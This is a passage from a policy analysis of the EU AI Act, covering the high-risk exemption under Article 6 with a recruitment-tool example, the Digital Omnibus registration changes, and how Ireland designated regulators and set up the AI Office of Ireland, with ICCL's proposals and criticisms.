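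Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the product goes on sale, register the product in the EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. The final Act does not include the three-month review that Parliament proposed. The Commission can add or modify grounds if there is reliable evidence that the rules cover harmless systems, and must delete a ground if evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

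### A tool that sorts job applications

The 2021 draft covered AI for recruitment and selection in general, so how a tool sorted applications made little difference, but under the final Act it matters a great deal. *Is your AI system high-risk?*, by McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, summarises the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

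| What the tool does | 2021 draft | Final Act, as the 2026 draft guidelines read it |
|---|---|---|
| Organises CVs in an internal database | High-risk | Can be exempt |
| Puts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight | High-risk | May be exempt as a preparatory task |
| Marks information as "useful" or "not useful" for the recruiter | High-risk | High-risk, because this is a value judgement |
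| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk, because this evaluates applicants and normally involves profiling |

The provider of the ranking tool might argue that a recruiter makes the final choice. That argument had some chance under the Council's "purely accessory" wording. The draft guidelines reject it, stating that human involvement does not change the classification and that a system that produces a specific recommendation does more than preparatory work. Even if the provider found a suitable ground for the exemption, the rule on profiling would normally prevent it from applying.

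The filing tool is harder to judge. Suppose it groups CVs by level of degree, and a recruiter opens only the folder for master's degrees. The tool has scored nobody, yet it has affected who gets an interview. Under the guidelines, the exemption depends on the use the provider intended, so the tool could keep its exemption unless the provider had promoted it for shortlisting.

### How well the safeguards work

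The case for the exemption is that Annex III covers whole activities, including their trivial parts. Software that schedules interviews is part of recruitment, but a scheduling conflict does not discriminate against anyone. Without an exemption, its provider would have to meet the same requirements as the provider of a ranking tool, and inspectors would have more harmless products to supervise. The draft guidelines, as Modulos quotes them, aim to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for most AI systems.

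The final text partly addresses the critics' objections. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission treats the four grounds as exhaustive and reads them narrowly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) likewise concludes that a provider apparently cannot rely on low risk alone. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* tells employers to expect "limited relief". Most tools that evaluate individuals should therefore remain high-risk, an outcome that Parliament's open-ended test of "significant risk" did not ensure.

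The draft guidelines also help with two older complaints. A provider cannot avoid the strict rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses, which addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about standard disclaimers. And if several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the guidelines treat them as one system. This is close to the test for combinations of low-risk systems that ICCL requested in 2021, although it is unclear how it would work when the systems come from unrelated companies.

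The signatories' concern that authorities are overstretched still applies. An authority sees the provider's reasoning only if it asks, and a provider that never registers may escape notice. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act high risk systems* mentions penalties for misclassification, but these deter companies only if somebody checks. The prior review Parliament proposed would have caught some mistakes, but would also have given the authorities more work.

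The Commission delayed legal certainty by missing its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the delay helped speed up the passage of the Digital Omnibus. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts, so national authorities may still disagree, as the signatories predicted.

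### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration duty for exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also shortens the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise why the system is not high-risk or name the member states where it is available. The original list, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, required both.

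The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still lists contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, its status, and the ground for the exemption. The public will be able to read that the filing tool's provider relies on "preparatory task", but not why. A national authority can demand the full assessment, but Article 6 gives no such right to a journalist or a rejected applicant.

Entries for high-risk systems still list the countries where each system is available, but entries for exempted systems don't. Even an Irish inspector looking for exempted hiring tools on sale in Ireland will have to get this information from another source. Article 49 puts registrations of police and migration systems in a non-public section of the database, so outsiders can scrutinize these systems less than others, although they are used where the state has the most power over people.

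The Omnibus also clarifies an exception based on when a system is first sold rather than how risky it is. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement of the Annex III rules to December 2027 gives providers sixteen more months to use this exception. A ranking tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If its provider intends it for public authorities, however, it must comply by August 2030.

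## Who enforces the Act in Ireland

National authorities have to catch providers that wrongly claim the exemption for Annex III systems or sell something that Article 5 bans. Ireland gave its authorities the powers to do so on 31 July 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. ICCL had been lobbying the government about the choice of authorities and their budgets since July 2024.

### ICCL's proposal

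That month Shrishak replied for ICCL to a government consultation on who should enforce the Act. He proposed a "part-distributed, part-centralised" structure. He did not object to dividing the work among several regulators, and for many systems he wanted the government to do just that:

- Existing product regulators would check AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
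- The Central Bank or the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman would supervise AI in financial services, including credit scoring.
- Any other Annex III sector that already had a market surveillance authority would keep it.
- A central authority, such as the Data Protection Commission, would police the bans and the remaining Annex III uses, and coordinate the other regulators.

The Data Protection Commission was a surprising candidate, because ICCL had spent years publishing figures on how slowly it handled GDPR cases. Shrishak gave no reason for the choice. A year later, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025), ICCL pointed out that no other regulator then on the government's list had a mandate covering fundamental rights. That is a good reason for recruitment tools or welfare systems, where the main danger is discrimination, but it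 does not explain how an authority that ICCL considered too slow would cope with a second law.

Shrishak wanted the central authority to employ enough technical experts to help all the other regulators, and the government to set up a pool of independent experts with no conflicts of interest. He also asked for a separate unit to run sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies test AI before selling it, so that this work would not take staff away from enforcement. He proposed a forum where trade unions, civil society groups and people who often experience the effects of AI, such as teachers and actors, would advise the regulators.

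Under Article 82 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority orders corrective action after consulting the fundamental rights body. Shrishak cited this article but overstated the rights bodies' power when he wrote that they can "require corrective action from the companies". Because they depend on the market surveillance authorities for this, the choice of those authorities matters more than the submission suggests.

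The government received 62 replies and found no clear consensus, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation*. Many respondents favoured a "hybrid" of central coordination and sector regulators. The American Chamber of Commerce suggested examining a more centralised model than ICCL's, in which a single market surveillance authority would consult sector bodies. Its reply appears in the Department's *Public consultation on AI Act submissions received*.

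### The authorities Ireland chose

The government began by giving nine rights bodies the role in Article 77 at the end of October 2024, days before the EU deadline. They include both bodies ICCL had asked for (the Data Protection Commission and IHREC), the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the electoral commission and the Ombudsman for Children.

In March 2025 Ireland chose a "distributed model" and named eight authorities to enforce the Act, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Health Products Regulatory Authority. In September Peter Burke, the minister for enterprise, confirmed a list of fifteen, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). The department said Ireland was one of the first six member states to reach this stage.

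The regulations of July 2025 covered only ten of the fifteen authorities announced, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026). The government had agreed to add five more but first had to amend the regulations. It did so through the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which took effect on 31 July 2026. A comparison of the lists suggests that the five were Coimisiún na Meán, the Workplace Relations Commission, the Health Services Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities. People would naturally complain to the first about a social media feed and to the second about a hiring tool.

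The 2025 regulations also gave the Data Protection Commission a much smaller role than ICCL had proposed. Lynch and Davis report that the regulations designated it for Article 74(8), which covers AI used in areas such as policing, migration and the courts. EU law already identifies data protection authorities for this work.

| Task | ICCL's proposal of July 2024 | The model Ireland adopted |
|---|---|---|
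| AI in regulated products | Existing product regulators | Existing product regulators |
| AI in financial services | Central Bank or the financial ombudsman | Central Bank |
| Bans and most Annex III uses | One central authority, such as the Data Protection Commission | Existing regulators, each within its own remit |
| Coordination and shared expertise | The same central authority | The AI Office of Ireland, which is not a market surveillance authority |
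| Fundamental rights bodies | At least IHREC and the Data Protection Commission | Nine bodies, including these two |
| Sandboxes | A separate unit with its own staff | The AI Office of Ireland |

The two models differ mainly on the bans and Annex III. The government's principle was to give each new task to a body that already had the right remit and expertise. The Law Society Gazette's *Eight bodies named to enforce EU’s AI Act* (2025) reports that Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said using existing regulators would make compliance easier for businesses. This is convincing for a maker of medical devices, which keeps the regulator that already knows its products, but a company that sells the same AI tool to banks, hospitals and shops may have to deal with several regulators. The law firm RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) advised companies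 to work out which authorities were likely to be competent for them, which would have been unnecessary with a single regulator.

Sector expertise is also less useful for enforcing the bans, because manipulation can occur in any sector. ICCL's case for a central authority was strongest for these bans. But ICCL's own experience with the GDPR is an argument for the government's model, because a slow central authority would hold up every case about a banned practice, while a delay at one of fifteen authorities would still let the others do their work.

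### The TikTok letter

In ICCL's letter to Burke of 3 July 2025, *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act*, Shrishak wrote that ICCL had material showing that TikTok's recommender systems seriously harmed children. In his view, the systems broke the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. ICCL wanted to file a complaint but could not, because the government had not said which authority would receive it. The March list named eight regulators without specifying who would enforce the bans, which had applied since February.

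ICCL's evidence came from lawsuits that fourteen US attorneys general had filed against TikTok in October 2024. ICCL had obtained and published an unredacted document from that litigation. Documents from a lawsuit present one side's case, so an Irish authority would have to test them. The legal argument is stronger than for most of the practices ICCL wanted banned, because Article 5 lists age among the vulnerabilities that AI must not exploit. ICCL would still have to show that the system distorts children's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

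The government published its first designation regulations on 29 July, but they seem to have done little for this complaint, since Coimisiún na Meán was not yet among the authorities. Having an authority to receive the complaint would not have been enough anyway. Shrishak (2025), in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* on ICCL's website, expected the bans to become "enforceable with sanctions" on 2 August 2025. This did not happen in Ireland because, as Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* explains, the AI Act required member states to lay down penalties by that date but did not itself give national regulators the power to impose them. Matheson therefore expected no enforcement until August 2026, although it thought that people could bring civil cases in the meantime.

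ICCL was right that the bans had no working enforcement in Ireland, though naming an authority would have solved only part of the problem. ICCL would hardly have done better in other member states, most of which had not designated their authorities either.

### The survey of the rights bodies

Two weeks after the letter, ICCL published a survey of the nine fundamental rights bodies. According to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*, seven replied, and none had received extra money for its new role. Some had heard that the government did not intend to provide any. The electoral commission and the Data Protection Commission did not reply.

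Shrishak said that the new powers required deep technical knowledge of AI and that, as far as ICCL knew, only the Data Protection Commission had it. The survey therefore lacks an answer from the only body that ICCL thought had the necessary knowledge. The finding about the other bodies is hard to dispute, because a public body knows whether its budget has gone up. IHREC confirmed the problem that October when it told a parliamentary committee that it needed ring-fenced funding over several years, as the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports.

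The Digital Omnibus has since made the shortage less urgent by delaying the Annex III rules. Until those rules apply, providers do not have to keep the documents that these bodies can demand. The extra time helps only if the government uses it to pay for training and recruitment. The funding chapter of the Irish law of 2026 deals with the AI Office of Ireland and provides nothing for the rights bodies.

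The Irish law may also weaken one of the rights bodies' powers. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, a rights body can ask a market surveillance authority to test the system. Article 77 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the authority to organise the test. Under section 59 of the Irish law, the authority considers the request and says what it proposes to do. It must organise testing if it has proposed that testing is needed. An authority could read this as permission to refuse, although EU law would prevail in a conflict.

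### The AI Office of Ireland

When ICCL appeared before parliament's AI committee in October 2025, the government planned to put the national AI office inside the Department of Enterprise. ICCL wanted an independent body similar to the Data Protection Commission, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*.

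Shrishak told the committee that the Department of Justice had used three chatbots to answer questions about immigration and international protection. Freedom of information requests showed that the department had held no tender and had not assessed the chatbots for risk or bias, as The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* reports. The example supports ICCL's view that the office should not belong to any department, because departments are among the AI users that need oversight. ICCL also asked for a public register of the algorithmic systems that public bodies use.

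The government published an outline of its bill in February 2026. IHREC's *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), issued on 13 May, objected to ministerial control of the planned office. IHREC argued that this conflicted with the AI Act, which requires national authorities to be independent and unbiased. It called the system under-resourced and repeated the demand for a register of public-sector AI.

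The full bill followed on 19 June. Unlike the outline, it did not make the AI Office a market surveillance authority, as the law firm William Fry pointed out. Parliament passed the bill quickly and without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of a definition in the part on fines.

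The AI Office of Ireland was established on the same day. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The government had appointed its chairwoman and board by 5 August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The department's announcement gave no figures for the office's staff or budget.

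ICCL got the separate body it had asked for, though with less freedom than it wanted. Under the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the office is a legal entity of its own and "independent in the performance of its functions". The minister for enterprise nevertheless has several means of influence:

- **Policy.** The minister can order the office in writing to follow government policy on AI, and must put a copy of the order before parliament. These orders cannot concern fines, the coordination of regulators, information sharing or access to experts.
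- **Appointments.** The minister appoints the board and chose the first chief executive. The board will choose later ones, with the minister's consent.
- **Staff.** The office needs the approval of two ministers to decide how many people it employs and what it pays them.
- **Money.** The minister "may" advance funds each year, in an amount agreed with the minister for public expenditure. The office has no guaranteed budget.

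The limits on policy orders answer part of IHREC's criticism. The orders can mostly cover only the promotion of AI, public awareness and advice to the minister, so they could not stop an investigation, and the office does not investigate companies anyway. Government control over hiring and funding is the greater risk, because a government could use it to keep the office weak without issuing an order. The chief executive would also find it hard to protest in public, since the law forbids chief executives to question the merits of government policy before parliamentary committees.

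Independence matters more for the authorities that do enforce the Act. The minister for enterprise is personally one of the market surveillance authorities and is also responsible for attracting technology companies to Ireland. This makes the Act's requirement of impartiality harder for the minister to satisfy than for the AI Office, a problem that neither ICCL nor IHREC stressed.

ICCL's worry that sandboxes would divert investigators is less serious now that the AI Office will run them, because the office has no investigators. A similar problem could still arise if the experts it provides to other regulators spend their time on sandboxes. The office must also keep an AI register, which will record breaches of the bans, serious incidents and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. ICCL and IHREC had wanted a register of the AI that public bodies use, but the law does not require the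 office's register to include this.

### Fines and complaints

The Irish authorities now have full enforcement powers. Their inspectors can enter business premises, demand passwords and buy AI products under a false identity, including remotely. A provider commits an offence if it refuses to hand over training data, or source code where the AI Act's conditions for access to it are met. The authorities can also prohibit or seize a product, or order a company to correct a breach.

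Fines take longer. The authority first notifies the company that it suspects a breach, and can then refer the case to an adjudicator. The minister appoints the adjudicators, but the law provides for their independence. If the adjudicator finds a breach and sets a fine, the company can appeal, and the decision takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission impose fines under their own laws instead. The AI Act sets the maximum amounts. The Oireachtas designed a procedure that strongly protects companies, which may prevent fines from being overturned but gives a well-funded company many opportunities for delay. ICCL has reason to watch how long the first case takes, given its experience with the GDPR.

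McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) confirms that national authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2026. People who want to complain about a banned practice can write to the relevant market surveillance authority or to the AI Office of Ireland, which makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint on. Complainants therefore no longer need to know which of the fifteen authorities is responsible, and the obstacle ICCL described in its TikTok letter has gone.

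The Irish office could still forward a complaint about TikTok to the European AI Office in Brussels. The Irish law allows it to forward complaints that concern Article 75 of the AI Act, which covers the cases that the European AI Office handles itself. In its 2025 omnibus, the Commission proposed adding AI in the largest online platforms to these cases.

Complainants have few rights after that. The office must tell them if it has sent their complaint elsewhere, but the section on complaints sets no deadline for a decision and does not make them a party to the case. ICCL had asked for both a deadline and party status in 2022. An authority can "take no further action" even if the complaint is neither frivolous nor trivial. It is unclear whether ICCL has filed its complaint about TikTok since the Irish law took effect.

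The government has promised further legislation, partly to implement the changes in the Digital Omnibus, and planned to introduce it in autumn 2026.
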